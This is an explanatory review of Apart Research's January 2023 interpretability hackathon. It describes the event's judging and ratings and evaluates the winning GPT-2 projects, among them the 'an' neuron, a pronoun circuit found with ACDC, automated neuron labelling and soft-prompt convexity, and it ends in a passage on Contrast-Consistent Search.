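# What Apart Research's second interpretability hackathon produced (January 2023)

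## The hackathon and the post that reported it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. In January 2023 Apart Research, which promotes AI safety work, ran a weekend hackathon on the subject. Participants formed small teams, picked a question about how a model works and submitted a report before a deadline, producing 15 projects in all. On 13 April 2023 a summary of the best ones appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, under the title "Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps" (from here on, the results post). Esben Kran of Apart Research, who organised the hackathon, wrote the post with Neel Nanda, who judged the hackathon. Both names appear on its entry in Kran's *Alignment Jam*, LessWrong's index of posts from the hackathon series.

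That series, also called Alignment Jam, is one of several Apart Research activities, which include a fellowship for aspiring researchers. The organisation's stated mission is to ensure that AI changes the world safely. The weekend hackathons were partly an experiment. An early announcement, *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, lists the questions as whether such events yield real research results, whether they raise participants' confidence as researchers, and whether they offer a scalable way into the field. The January projects mostly help answer the first question, because the reports are public and other people have had years to build on them.

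### The weekend

According to the event page, Alignment Jam (2023), participants were to spend 48 hours on a project in groups of two to six. The programme opened with a talk at 17:00 Central European Time on Friday 20 January and closed with an awards ceremony on Sunday evening, though the entry form stayed open until early Monday. Teams met at local sites or online, and talked to the organisers on Discord. Local AI safety and machine learning groups could sign up to host a site.

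The organisers supplied starter templates so that teams could spend the weekend on research instead of on getting code to run, and pointed participants to a list of more than 200 research ideas that Nanda had compiled. The limits on team size seem to have been loose, since one of the four winning projects had a single author and another had nine.

Nanda was the hackathon's speaker and judge, and supplied its list of ideas. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview released two weeks after the hackathon, described Nanda as a Cambridge graduate who had worked with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic on the inner workings of transformers, and who was now doing independent research and producing resources to build up the field. Some teams also built on Nanda's software, such as Neuroscope, a website that shows which texts activate each neuron of a model most strongly. The comments in the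 results post therefore come from someone who knew the methods very well and had a stake in seeing people use them. They are useful, but they are one expert's quick reading of weekend work rather than peer review.

### Which hackathon was it?

The results post opens with an invitation to a different hackathon from the one it reports, though the two are easy to confuse. The invitation is to an "interpretability hackathon 2.0" held that same weekend, starting the day after the post appeared.

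Apart Research had run its first interpretability hackathon on 11–13 November 2022, as its next event after the one covered in *Results from the language model hackathon*. A hackathon on AI testing followed on 16–18 December, for which Apart Research reported 11 projects from 34 participants. This order makes the January hackathon the fourth, which matches a note in one of its entries, Yoann Poupart's *Iterative summarization interpretability*, that the project was made for "Alignment jam #4".

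The April event was thus the third on interpretability, despite the label "2.0". Its announcement, *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, gives the dates as 14–16 April and calls it the third collaboration with Nanda. Lausanne AI Alignment, a local host in Switzerland, advertised the event on its *AI safety Hackathon* page as the seventh jam in the series. None of the April projects appears in the results post.

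Kran and Nanda published the results of the November 2022 hackathon four days after it closed. The January results took almost twelve weeks, and by then one winning team had published its own, more polished account. The results post prints the abstract from that account instead of the one the team submitted at the hackathon, so its entry for this project does not show only what the team produced that weekend.

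### Attendance and entries

The results post for the January hackathon reports 15 projects, online participation plus 11 locations, and $2,200 in prizes, but gives no attendance figure. For the November 2022 hackathon, Apart Research had reported 147 sign-ups, 25 entries submitted by about 70 people, five locations and the same prize money.

Alignment Jam's event page sorts the entries by where the teams worked. It lists 14: six from online teams, two each from the London EA Hub and Edinburgh, and one each from Budapest, Copenhagen, Oxford and Israel. The 15th is probably Stefan Heimersheim and Jonathan Ng's *Trafo Mech Int on the web!*, a web app whose entry page lists no location. Even if those two worked at a seventh location, at least four of the 11 locations produced no entry.

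### Judging

Everyone who submitted a project could rate the others from one to five stars on five criteria:

- **ML safety:** how well the result informs alignment and the understanding of neural networks.
- **Mechanistic interpretability:** how informative it is for that field, for instance through a new method.
- **Novelty:** whether the result is new and surprising.
- **Generality:** whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two prompts.
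- **Reproducibility:** whether others could easily rerun the work and would expect the same outcome.

The judges were then to pick four winners, "informed by" these ratings. The results post names only Nanda as a judge, although several entry pages have two anonymous comments from judges.

The prize results differed considerably from the ratings. The clearest case is *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kran, Bart Bussmann, John Litborn and Elliot Davies. The team compared a transformer whose weights a compiler had written from a short program, so that its workings were known in advance, with one that had learned the same task from data. The entry ranked first for novelty, with 4.500 stars, and for ML safety, with 3.750, but won none of the four prizes.

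Two other entries also ranked first on a criterion without winning a prize. *Interactive Layerscope*, a tool by Víctor Levoso, Alejandro González and Chris Lonsberry for viewing every neuron in a layer at once, came first for generality with 4.333. Heimersheim and Ng's web app came first for reproducibility with 4.400. Among the prize winners, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer's *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* came first for mechanistic interpretability and took second place in the judge's choice. But third place went to Michelle Lo's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, which the participants had ranked twelfth for ML safety.

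| Entry | Ratings received | ML safety | Mechanistic interpretability | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformers (Kran and colleagues) | 4 | 3.750 (1st) | 4.250 (5th) | not chosen |
| Pronoun circuit (Mathwin and Corlouer) | 7 | 3.429 (4th) | 4.571 (1st) | 2nd |
| Feature neurons (Lo) | 4 | 2.750 (12th) | 4.250 (5th) | 3rd |
| Layer viewer (Levoso and colleagues) | 3 | 3.000 (8th) | 4.333 (3rd) | not chosen |
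| Web app (Heimersheim and Ng) | 5 | 3.200 (7th) | 3.800 (8th) | not chosen |

The ratings were a weak guide in any case, because there were so few of them. In November the average entry had received almost nine. In January the compiled-transformer project came first with four, and if one of those raters had given it two fewer stars for ML safety, its score would have fallen to 3.250, below the pronoun circuit in fourth place. The site that hosted the hackathon corrects for small numbers of ratings, but only for entries with fewer than the median. Poupart's entry had two ratings, and the site cut its raw ML safety score from 3.500 to 2.858. The adjusted score is √(2/3) times the raw one, which implies that the median January entry had three ratings.

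Kran, the organiser, was also a member of the top-rated team. The published rules don't mention organisers' entries, so it is unclear whether the team was eligible for a prize. The lack of a prize may have a more ordinary explanation. A judge called the comparison a natural one that nobody seemed to have tried before, but described the analysis as "pretty limited", with no attempt to work out how the trained model did its task. A project like that could well earn a high score for novelty and no prize, though Kran's role may also have counted.

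### What the post contains

The results post covers the four winners at length. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes it produce "an" instead of "a". Mathwin and Corlouer used an automatic search to find the components of GPT-2 Small that select the right gendered pronoun for a name. Lo automated the search for neurons that respond to words with related meanings, and had GPT-3 describe what each group of words had in common. In *Soft prompts are convex sets*, Amir Sarid and eight teammates trained sequences of vectors to replace a written prompt, and tested whether blends of several sequences still worked.

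For each winner, the post gives an abstract, a short explanation of the method, a link to the code and Nanda's full comment. The explanation for the "an" project goes through the method step by step, while the one for soft prompts is a single sentence. The explanations mostly restate what the teams reported. Nearly all the criticism in the post is in Nanda's comments, which are informal but specific. He questions particular numbers and suggests control experiments. His comments on the pronoun and feature-neuron projects are identical to one of the two anonymous judge's comments on each project's entry page. The post omits the other comment, which in both cases is warmer and less detailed.

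After the winners, the post lists five more projects, with a line or less on each. They are the compiled transformers, the layer viewer, the web app, a method for placing attention heads on a map by similarity, and an extension of a technique for extracting what a model internally represents as true. The post does not mention *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, which tied for third on mechanistic interpretability with a score of 4.333.

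### How a transformer chooses between "a" and "an"

Most of the winning work was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all modern language models.

Given the prompt "I climbed the apple tree and picked", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A good prediction is " an" (the space is part of the token, as Miller and Neo point out in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023)). If the tree is a lemon tree, " a" is better. The right article depends on the word after it, but the model produces only one token at a time, so it scores " an" before "apple" has been written. Something about the likely noun must already affect the article's score. Miller and Neo's hackathon submission, *We Discovered An Neuron*, started from this puzzle.

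The model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of numbers (1,280 of them in GPT-2 Large), and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The embedding does not depend on context. In an example from 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, the word "mole" has the same embedding whatever it means in the sentence.

This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. The rest of the network consists of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), and every part reads the current vector and adds another one to it. Nothing gets overwritten. At the end, the stream at any position is simply a sum:

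final vector = embedding + position vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At " picked", a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including that one. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at " picked". This lets information from " apple", several tokens back, reach the position where the model has to choose the article.

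MLP neurons don't move information between positions. As 3Blue1Brown explains, the vector at each position goes through the same operations separately in this step. Each neuron has input weights and output weights. It takes the dot product of its input weights with the stream (multiplying matching entries and adding up the results), adds a constant, and passes the total through a curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by this activation and adds them to the stream, so an inactive neuron adds almost nothing and a strongly active one pushes the stream in a fixed direction. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 5,120 neurons in each, about 184,000 in total.

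After the last layer the model rescales the stream at " picked" and takes its dot product with a vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. GPT-2 reuses the embedding table for this, so the vector that represents " an" as an input also serves to score it as an output. The scores are called logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, and for any two tokens it makes the ratio of their probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits:

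P(" an") / P(" a") = exp(logit of " an" − logit of " a")

If the logits for " a" and " an" are equal, the two articles are equally likely. If the logit for " an" is higher by 1, " an" is about 2.7 times as likely as " a", and if it is higher by 2, about 7.4 times. This difference alone determines how likely one article is relative to the other. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change or remove the contribution of a single head or neuron, run the rest of the model again and measure how much the difference changes.

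## Evidence from intervening on GPT-2: the "an" neuron and the pronoun circuit

Miller and Neo first needed a prompt on which the model clearly prefers " an". Such prompts turned out to be rare, and they switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, they used this prompt: "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The first sentence leads the model to expect an article after "picked" instead of a word like "up". GPT-2 Large gives " an" a 64% probability of coming next.

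### Narrowing the search to one layer

To find where this preference arises, the team began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step after an earlier layer to show which token is ahead. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Miller and Neo plotted the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" after each layer. For roughly the first 30 layers, the difference moved towards " a". It then jumped in favour of " an" after the MLP in layer 31 (the 32nd of 36, counting from zero). They think the earlier layers predict an article and favour " a" because it is more common.

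The logit lens only shows where the score changes. To test what causes the change, the team used activation patching:

1. Run the "clean" prompt, with the apple tree, and save the output of every layer.
2. Run a "corrupted" prompt that has "lemon" in place of "apple". The model now prefers " a".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer swap in the saved output from the clean run. Let the later layers compute from there.
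4. Measure how far the swap moves the model back towards " an", then repeat for the next layer.

Because the prompts differ in a single word, a layer can only have an effect here if its output depends on which fruit the prompt names. The team reported the effect as the share of the logit difference that the swap recovers. If D is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", then

share recovered = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

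A share of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 100% means it fully restored the clean prompt's preference. A negative share means it pushed the model further towards " a". Recovering 50% may not be enough to make the model prefer " an". If D were 2 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a 50% recovery would bring it to 0, making the two articles equally likely.

Among the attention layers, layer 26 stood out, and the team took this as the point where information about " apple" reaches " picked". Two MLP layers, 0 and 31, also had large effects. Layer 0's effect was unsurprising, as the write-up quotes Nanda's guess that GPT-2's first MLP works as an extension of the embedding, in which case restoring its output is close to putting the word "apple" back. Layer 31's effect still needed explaining.

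### Neuron 892

The neurons within one MLP layer don't feed into each other, so the team could patch them one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference. Patching all of layer 31 recovered 49%, so the other 5,119 neurons together either contributed nothing or reduced the recovery very slightly.

Nanda wrote that he was surprised this worked, and that he had not seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to neurons before. But a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues had patched neurons as well as attention heads, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, which Joseph Miller later wrote with Chughtai and Saunders (2024).

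Restoring layer 31 recovered only half of the difference, although the logit lens had made that layer look responsible for nearly all of it. When a reader asked about the other half, the team suggested that a later MLP, perhaps layer 33, adds to the score of " a" in the corrupted run, and that restoring layer 31 does little to stop it. They did not test this.

The bigger limit is that all of this evidence comes from one pair of prompts. Nanda asked how many things the team had tried, and a reader of the write-up wondered whether they had tested many similar contrasts and reported the one that worked. The team replied that " a" versus " an" was the first thing they looked at. That answers the concern about selection, but it doesn't show whether neuron 892 matters in other sentences. The team acknowledged this and gave it as their reason for looking at the neuron in other ways.

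### What the February write-up added

The abstract of the weekend submission relies on patching each neuron in turn and mentions "further evidence" without specifying it. Nanda, commenting on this version, said he was mainly convinced by the patching results and called the rest weaker and "not very principled". Miller and Neo then extended the work for the write-up they published in February 2023.

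The team added a test on ordinary text, running a varied collection of about 10 million tokens through the model. For each token, they recorded how active neuron 892 was and whether " an" was the model's top prediction. The more active the neuron, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was, though the trend was somewhat noisy. This is a correlation, but it covers a much wider range of text than prompts about fruit trees.

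In the same test, the model ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred about 12,000 times. The team describes this as under-prediction, but it isn't necessarily a fault. If " an" has a 15% chance of coming next and " a" has 60%, a model with perfectly accurate probabilities will always rank " a" first. The low count explains why good prompts were so hard to find.

The write-up also looked at how the neuron affects the output. Since the model scores tokens by dot products with their embeddings, Miller and Neo defined

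congruence of neuron n with token t = (output weights of n) · (embedding of t)

The neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is its activation times this number, apart from the final rescaling. Neuron 892 has a much higher congruence with " an" than any other neuron in the model. Its next most congruent tokens include " An", "An" and "an".

The team could calculate congruence from the model's weights without running any prompts, so they could search all of the roughly 184,000 neurons. For each token, their first search found the most congruent neuron and measured how much more congruent it was than the runner-up. This search found a neuron in layer 28 for " though". But on the large text collection, its activity matched predictions of " though" much less cleanly than neuron 892's activity matched predictions of " an". This was because the layer 28 neuron also promotes " however", and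 the test counted a miss whenever " however" was the top prediction.

The second search required exclusivity in both directions. It kept only pairs in which the neuron is the token's most congruent neuron and the token is the neuron's most congruent token. It then ranked the pairs by multiplying two gaps:

score = (neuron's lead over the token's second-best neuron) × (token's lead over the neuron's second-best token)

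The top pair was a neuron in layer 33 and the token "i". For all five highest-scoring pairs, the neuron's activity correlated strongly with predictions of its token. Five pairs from the top of the ranking are weak evidence about those further down, and the team wrote "We don't know" in answer to whether congruence measures how far a neuron predicts a token. Attention heads or a combination of weaker neurons could also produce the token, and later layers could cancel the neuron's effect. A highly congruent neuron that is seldom active also contributes little. When a reader brought up scale, the team agreed that they had not really looked at how the rest of the network drives the neuron.

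### Nanda's criticisms after the write-up

Nanda had complained that the submission did not look at the neuron's direct effect on the logits, and had suggested multiplying its output weights by the matrix that scores tokens. Congruence is this calculation, and it largely addresses his complaint. He had also said the team should plot the neuron's activity on other passages, which the tests on ordinary text address.

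Nanda's complaint about ablation has not been resolved. The submission flipped the sign of the neuron's activation and called this ablation. Ablation means removing a component's contribution by setting it to zero or, as Nanda preferred, to its average or its value on a random other text. GPT-2's neurons almost never have strongly negative activations, so flipping the sign puts the model in a state it doesn't reach in normal use, and that alone might cause any damage. The write-up reports neither the flip nor a proper ablation. So we know that restoring neuron 892 pushes the model towards " an" on the lemon prompt, but not how removing it would affect the prediction on the apple prompt. The team found other neurons with fairly high congruence with " an", and these might partly compensate if neuron 892 were removed.

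Nanda also wanted to know what activates the neuron. The team told a reader that they had looked briefly at the alignment between the residual stream and the neuron's input weights at each layer. It began to build at layer 16, and no single earlier layer stood out, which was partly why they didn't investigate further. Nanda had also hoped someone would repeat the experiment on other models, but the write-up doesn't include that either.

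The project therefore only partly answered its original question of how the model chooses which article to use, as the write-up acknowledges. Hanna and Ameisen studied this question in five Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Their prompts include "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct article depends on "accountant", a noun that isn't in the prompt. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. In these models, they found features (patterns of activity that tend to represent one concept) for the planned noun that were already active before the article. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Much of the effect came through other features that promote an article.

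Neuron 892 looks like the last step in a process of this kind, though GPT-2 is a different model and its task was easier. The word "apple" is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to work out the noun, which may be why a model with under a billion parameters can do the task at all.

### From a neuron to a circuit

Mathwin and Corlouer tried to trace the full path from input to output. They gave GPT-2 Small questions such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with " he". The corrupted version begins with "That person", which doesn't indicate gender.

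They searched for the circuit with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a tool by Arthur Conmy that was then new. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how it works. ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, which a researcher can split further by token position, and a connection runs from one node's output to a later node's input. Starting from the model's output and working backwards, the algorithm takes each connection in turn and replaces what passes along it with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then deletes the connection for good if

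D(without the connection) − D(with it) < threshold

Here D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, applied to the predictions of the full model and the trimmed one. The parts of the model that remain after trimming are the circuit.

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit that is easier to read but may do the task badly. ACDC can also miss components that matter. If two components do the same job and either would be enough, it deletes the first one it tests and keeps the other.

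An appendix to the ACDC paper describes the circuit that the algorithm finds on Mathwin and Corlouer's 100 examples with a threshold of 0.05. Information about gender travels in three steps:

1. At the name, head 0.4 (head 4 in layer 0) and the first MLP process the name's embedding, and MLPs in the next few layers process it further.
2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 look back at the name and bring the information to the word " is", where the MLP in layer 7 works on it.
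3. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 look back at " is" and pass the result to the output, which raises the score of the right pronoun.

Heads at the end of the prompt read from " is", a verb that has nothing to do with gender, even though they could attend directly to "Dave". The MLP at the " is" position has more incoming connections than any other node in the circuit. According to Conmy and colleagues, simpler tools could not have found its importance.

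Mathwin and Corlouer checked this route against the unmodified model. In a normal run, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to " is". The team also patched individual paths through " is", and the results supported that token's importance. These checks matter because they don't depend on which connections ACDC kept.

### 65% of the performance with 5% of the parts

According to the results post, the main circuit performs 65% as well as the full model while using only 5% of the model's (head, token) pairs, where a pair is one attention head at one position in the sentence.

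Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look sparser than it is. In his comment on the project's entry page, he guessed that most words in the sentence are irrelevant to the task, which would rule out most pairs before the search begins. The example sentence has ten tokens. If only the name, " is" and the last token mattered, a circuit with 5% of all pairs would contain about 17% of the relevant ones. Counting heads also leaves out the MLPs, and Conmy and colleagues found that MLPs matter more, relative to attention heads, in this task than in the name-prediction task that researchers usually study.

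A low percentage is common on simple sentences like those in Mathwin and Corlouer's prompts. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) also reports that a small fraction of component–token pairs nearly matches the model on basic prompts, but that harder prompts need substantially more.

The 65% figure depends on the method of measurement. Miller and colleagues tested a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit that predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. The original researchers had found that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so an average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

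Nanda also objected to the baseline. "Dave" differs from "That person" both in being a name and in revealing a gender. Parts of the model that only detect a name, or link a pronoun back to it, also behave differently on the two prompts, so ACDC will tend to keep them. Nanda would have used a name of the opposite gender, such as "Sarah", as the baseline. Those general parts should then behave much the same on both prompts and drop out, leaving the parts that distinguish "he" from "she". Miller and Neo's fruit prompts already had this form, since "apple" and "lemon" differ in little that matters except the article.

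The baseline may also explain a result that surprised Nanda. The team had reported that the name affects both the value at " is" and the key, which influences how much attention that word gets. Nanda suspected some kind of grammatical circuit. If the key mostly indicates that a name came earlier, the effect should shrink when the baseline is a name of the opposite gender.

Miller and colleagues later argued that, in general, the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. By that standard, "That person" is a legitimate baseline for the whole task of producing the right pronoun after a name, but a poor one for isolating how GPT-2 represents gender. The 65% and 5% should therefore be read as figures for the whole task.

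### How a circuit can outperform its model

Mathwin and Corlouer found different circuits at different thresholds, including one that scored higher than the full model despite being smaller. The results post lists this among its main findings. Nanda singled out the discussion of the threshold as an important contribution.

A circuit can score higher than the full model by leaving out components that lower the score of the correct answer. In the name-prediction circuit, certain heads do this, which keeps the model from being overconfident. Leaving them out raises the logit difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for that task with an average logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model.

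Conmy and colleagues give a clearer case, from a small model that fills in the documentation of Python functions:

| | Connections | Average logit difference | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| ACDC circuit, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| ACDC circuit, threshold 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |

The middle circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, but its predictions differ from the model's. The smallest circuit favours wrong answers on average. Only the threshold changed in the procedure that produced these circuits, but other settings also affect the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several at once and found many different circuits for one task in GPT-2 Small.

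So a higher score is not automatically better if the aim is to explain the model. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* gives the usual definition of a faithful circuit as one that scores close to the full model, which makes 120% as far off as 80%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measures how well circuits perform separately from how closely they match the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the measure of closeness to explain the model's full algorithm.

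Even a close match between a circuit and the full model can be misleading. A comment on the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* warns that removing many components from a large network can produce almost any result, because important components may happen to cancel out. The results post gives neither the score of the pronoun circuit that outperformed the model nor a comparison of its predictions with the model's. The circuit could be a cleaner version of GPT-2's method, or it could lack components that normally counteract that method.

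## Evidence from word similarity, prompt training and visual tools

The other two winning projects changed only the model's input. Lo swapped words and watched how a neuron's activation changed. Amir Sarid's team trained vectors to replace a written prompt and checked whether GPT-2 still did the task. Experiments like these can show how a neuron or an answer depends on the input, but not which internal components produce the answer. The "an" project used activation patching to look for those components.

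### Lo's method for labelling neurons

A person using Neuroscope still has to read each neuron's top texts and guess what they have in common. Lo tried to automate that job, using data scraped from the site. The method has three steps:

1. Take the 20 texts that most activate a neuron and compare the tokens it responds to, using FastText, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. Keep the neuron if its tokens are similar enough.
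2. For each of these tokens, look up the five most similar words in FastText and try them as substitutes. Keep those that raise the neuron's activation.
3. Give GPT-3 the resulting tokens, each in a window of seven tokens of context, and have it describe what they share.

The second step provides the best evidence. If the top texts for a neuron all contain "happy", the neuron may simply detect that word. If "glad" and "cheerful" also activate it, it more likely responds to their shared meaning. Changing the input this way is a small experiment, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron's output, or whether the model's predictions would change without it.

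Lo reported that the method worked on several language models and presented it as a way to flag promising neurons for people to investigate. A rough label can be good enough for that purpose.

### The "1" in "Page: 1"

Nanda's main criticism was that the descriptions were not specific enough. His example was neuron 134 in layer 6 of solu-8l-pile, an eight-layer model. He said the neuron activates on the "1" in "Page: 1" in one document format in the Pile, a large collection of text.

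Suppose the label for this neuron were "the number 1". That label would fit all 20 top texts, but it would also imply that the neuron responds to the "1" in "Chapter 1" or "1 apple", which it shouldn't if Nanda is right. Checking the top texts can't expose the mistake, because the method picks them for their high activation. Finding it requires texts that match the label but don't activate the neuron.

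The first two steps don't help with a neuron like this. Twenty copies of the same token are perfectly similar, so the neuron passes the filter. Replacing "1" with "2" leaves "Page:" and the rest of the document in place, so it can't show that the neuron depends on them. Nanda suggested also substituting the five tokens before the current one, which would include "Page" here. GPT-3 gets some context in the third step, but seven tokens are probably too few to identify a document format.

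Nanda pointed out that tokens that are only pieces of words cause another problem. If a neuron responds to the last fragment of a long word, the FastText vector for that fragment may contain little information about the word's meaning. It is also unclear what would count as a similar token.

The basic recipe was still in use in 2025, with much better tests. As *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes it, one language model writes a description from five to 20 top examples, and a language model also scores that description. Researchers now often describe features instead of individual neurons. They extract these features from a model's activity with tools called sparse autoencoders.

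One test generates new texts from the description and checks whether they activate the feature. "The number 1" would score poorly, since most texts containing a 1 have nothing to do with page numbers. Another test checks whether the description distinguishes activating texts from random ones, though slightly broad descriptions can still score well. A third strengthens or removes the feature while the model generates text, then checks whether the description fits the result. Lo's method lacked this kind of internal intervention. Even so, Boggust and colleagues note that recent work on circuits of features still needed skilled people to relabel the features.

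### Soft prompts

Instead of writing a prompt in words, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained the embeddings directly, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The result is a soft prompt. If it has L vectors of d numbers each, training searches through L × d numbers for

best P = the P that minimises the average of −log p(correct answer | P, question)

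The trained vectors don't have to match any real token.

Sarid's team trained soft prompts for GPT-2 several times on the same task, such as simple addition, and each run produced different vectors. Blends of these vectors had a similar success rate, so the team concluded that the solutions to a task might all belong to one convex set.

A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1:

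mixture = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

Suppose a soft prompt were a single vector of two numbers, and two runs ended at A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 4). Mixing a quarter of A with three quarters of B gives

0.25 × (2, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 4) = (0.5, 3)

With a real soft prompt, the same calculation applies to every number in every vector. A set is convex if every such mixture of its members also belongs to it. A filled disc is convex, but a ring is not, because the point halfway between two opposite points on the ring is in the hole.

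### What the mixtures can and can't show

Successful mixtures make the claim more plausible but can't prove it, because a single failed mixture would disprove it. In the example, GPT-2 could do the task with A, B and (0.5, 3) but fail at the midpoint (1, 2). The training runs could also have missed good prompts in a distant region.

Whether the solutions form a convex set also depends on the score a prompt needs to count as a solution. If GPT-2 gets 80% of the questions right with prompt A or B, and 76% with a mixture of the two, the mixture counts as a solution at a cut-off of 75% but not at 80%. A "similar success rate" may therefore support convexity at one cut-off and contradict it at another.

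The starting points of the training runs also matter, but the results post doesn't give them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues initialised their soft prompts with the embeddings of real tokens in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026). After training, 84–100% of the vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other, although in five of the six models they had moved far from it. If Sarid's team started every run from the same point, the solutions may have been close together, which would make successful mixtures less surprising.

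Research on the weights of whole networks gives some reason for caution. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the midpoint between two independently trained networks often performs much worse than either network. Straight-line mixing tends to work when the networks share the early part of their training, or when researchers first rearrange the units of one to match the other. Soft prompts are inputs, not weights, and may behave differently, but the same experiment could be run on them. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) measured performance along the line between two trained solutions, and separately compared different starting points and different orders of the training data.

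The set of all possible solutions may also not be convex. Learn Prompting, a teaching website, describes a hypothesis that for any task and any unrelated text, some soft prompt does the task well even though its nearest match in words is that text. If so, the good prompts for addition and the good prompts for multiplication are both spread widely through the space. Two convex sets that large would probably overlap, and a prompt in the overlap would have to make GPT-2 both add and multiply the same two numbers. Convexity is more believable for the smaller region that training tends to reach.

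Nanda was "not sure how compelled" he was by the specific results, but he liked the idea and was impressed by how much the team had done on a technically hard project.

It is unclear whether anyone has since tested the convexity claim directly. Zhang and colleagues combine soft prompts by placing them one after another, which leaves every trained vector unchanged. They trained four prompts separately for mathematics, code, science and following instructions. Using all four together raised a model's average score on four benchmarks from 50.41 to 67.83, compared with 65.38 when each benchmark got only its own prompt. They also cite ATTEMPT, a 2022 method that mixes soft prompts but is designed for learning across several tasks. Neither method tests whether separate solutions to one task form a convex set.

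Even a proof of convexity would only describe which inputs work, not explain what GPT-2 does with them. Translating the vectors into words is unreliable. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from ordinary language.

Zhang and colleagues learned more by intervening on attention. They studied a soft prompt that had made a model better at mathematics by getting it to check intermediate results more often. The model kept 80% of the improvement when only the answer tokens could attend to the soft prompt, and 33% when only the input tokens could. The prompt therefore seems to have most of its effect while the model writes its answer, and less while it processes the question. The hackathon project included no comparable experiment.

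### A compiled model as an answer key

Of the five other projects named in the results post, the one by Kran and colleagues came closest to testing an explanation. The team used Tracr, a compiler for a small language called RASP, to build a transformer that reverses a list, and compared its neuron activations and attention patterns with those of a transformer trained on the same task.

The compiled model can serve as an answer key, but there may be several ways to reverse a list, and a trained model can use a different one and still be correct. Similar attention patterns would suggest that the two models share a method but wouldn't prove it.

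The team reported that only the attention heads in layer four seemed relevant, and that attention in the first three layers appeared redundant. A judge thought the evidence didn't support this, because it showed only that the earlier heads weren't obviously doing anything relevant. A proper test would have been to delete those heads and check whether the model could still reverse the list.

The judge also asked whether the lists had varied in length during training. For a list of fixed length n, the output at position i is always the input at position n + 1 − i. With five items, for example, position 1 copies from position 5 and position 2 from position 4. A model could learn these pairs of positions. If the length varies, the model also has to take the length into account, so the same success would be stronger evidence that it had learned to reverse lists in general.

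The judge suggested using a much smaller model, perhaps with one layer, or with two attention layers and no MLPs, because it would be easier to understand. The trained model's MLP neurons were promising to study, since few were active and some switched sharply on and off.

### Similar heads and consistent answers

The results post doesn't explain how the map of attention heads measures similarity. Such a map could help a researcher choose which heads to study together, but similar heads may have different functions. For example, two heads can attend to the same word but add quite different vectors to the residual stream.

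Another team worked on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for extracting what a model internally represents as true without telling it which answers are correct. As *RFC possible ways to expand on discovering latent knowledge* explains, CCS takes yes-no questions, pairs each with both answers and records the model's internal representation of each version. It then trains a small probe to turn the two representations into probabilities, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising

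loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

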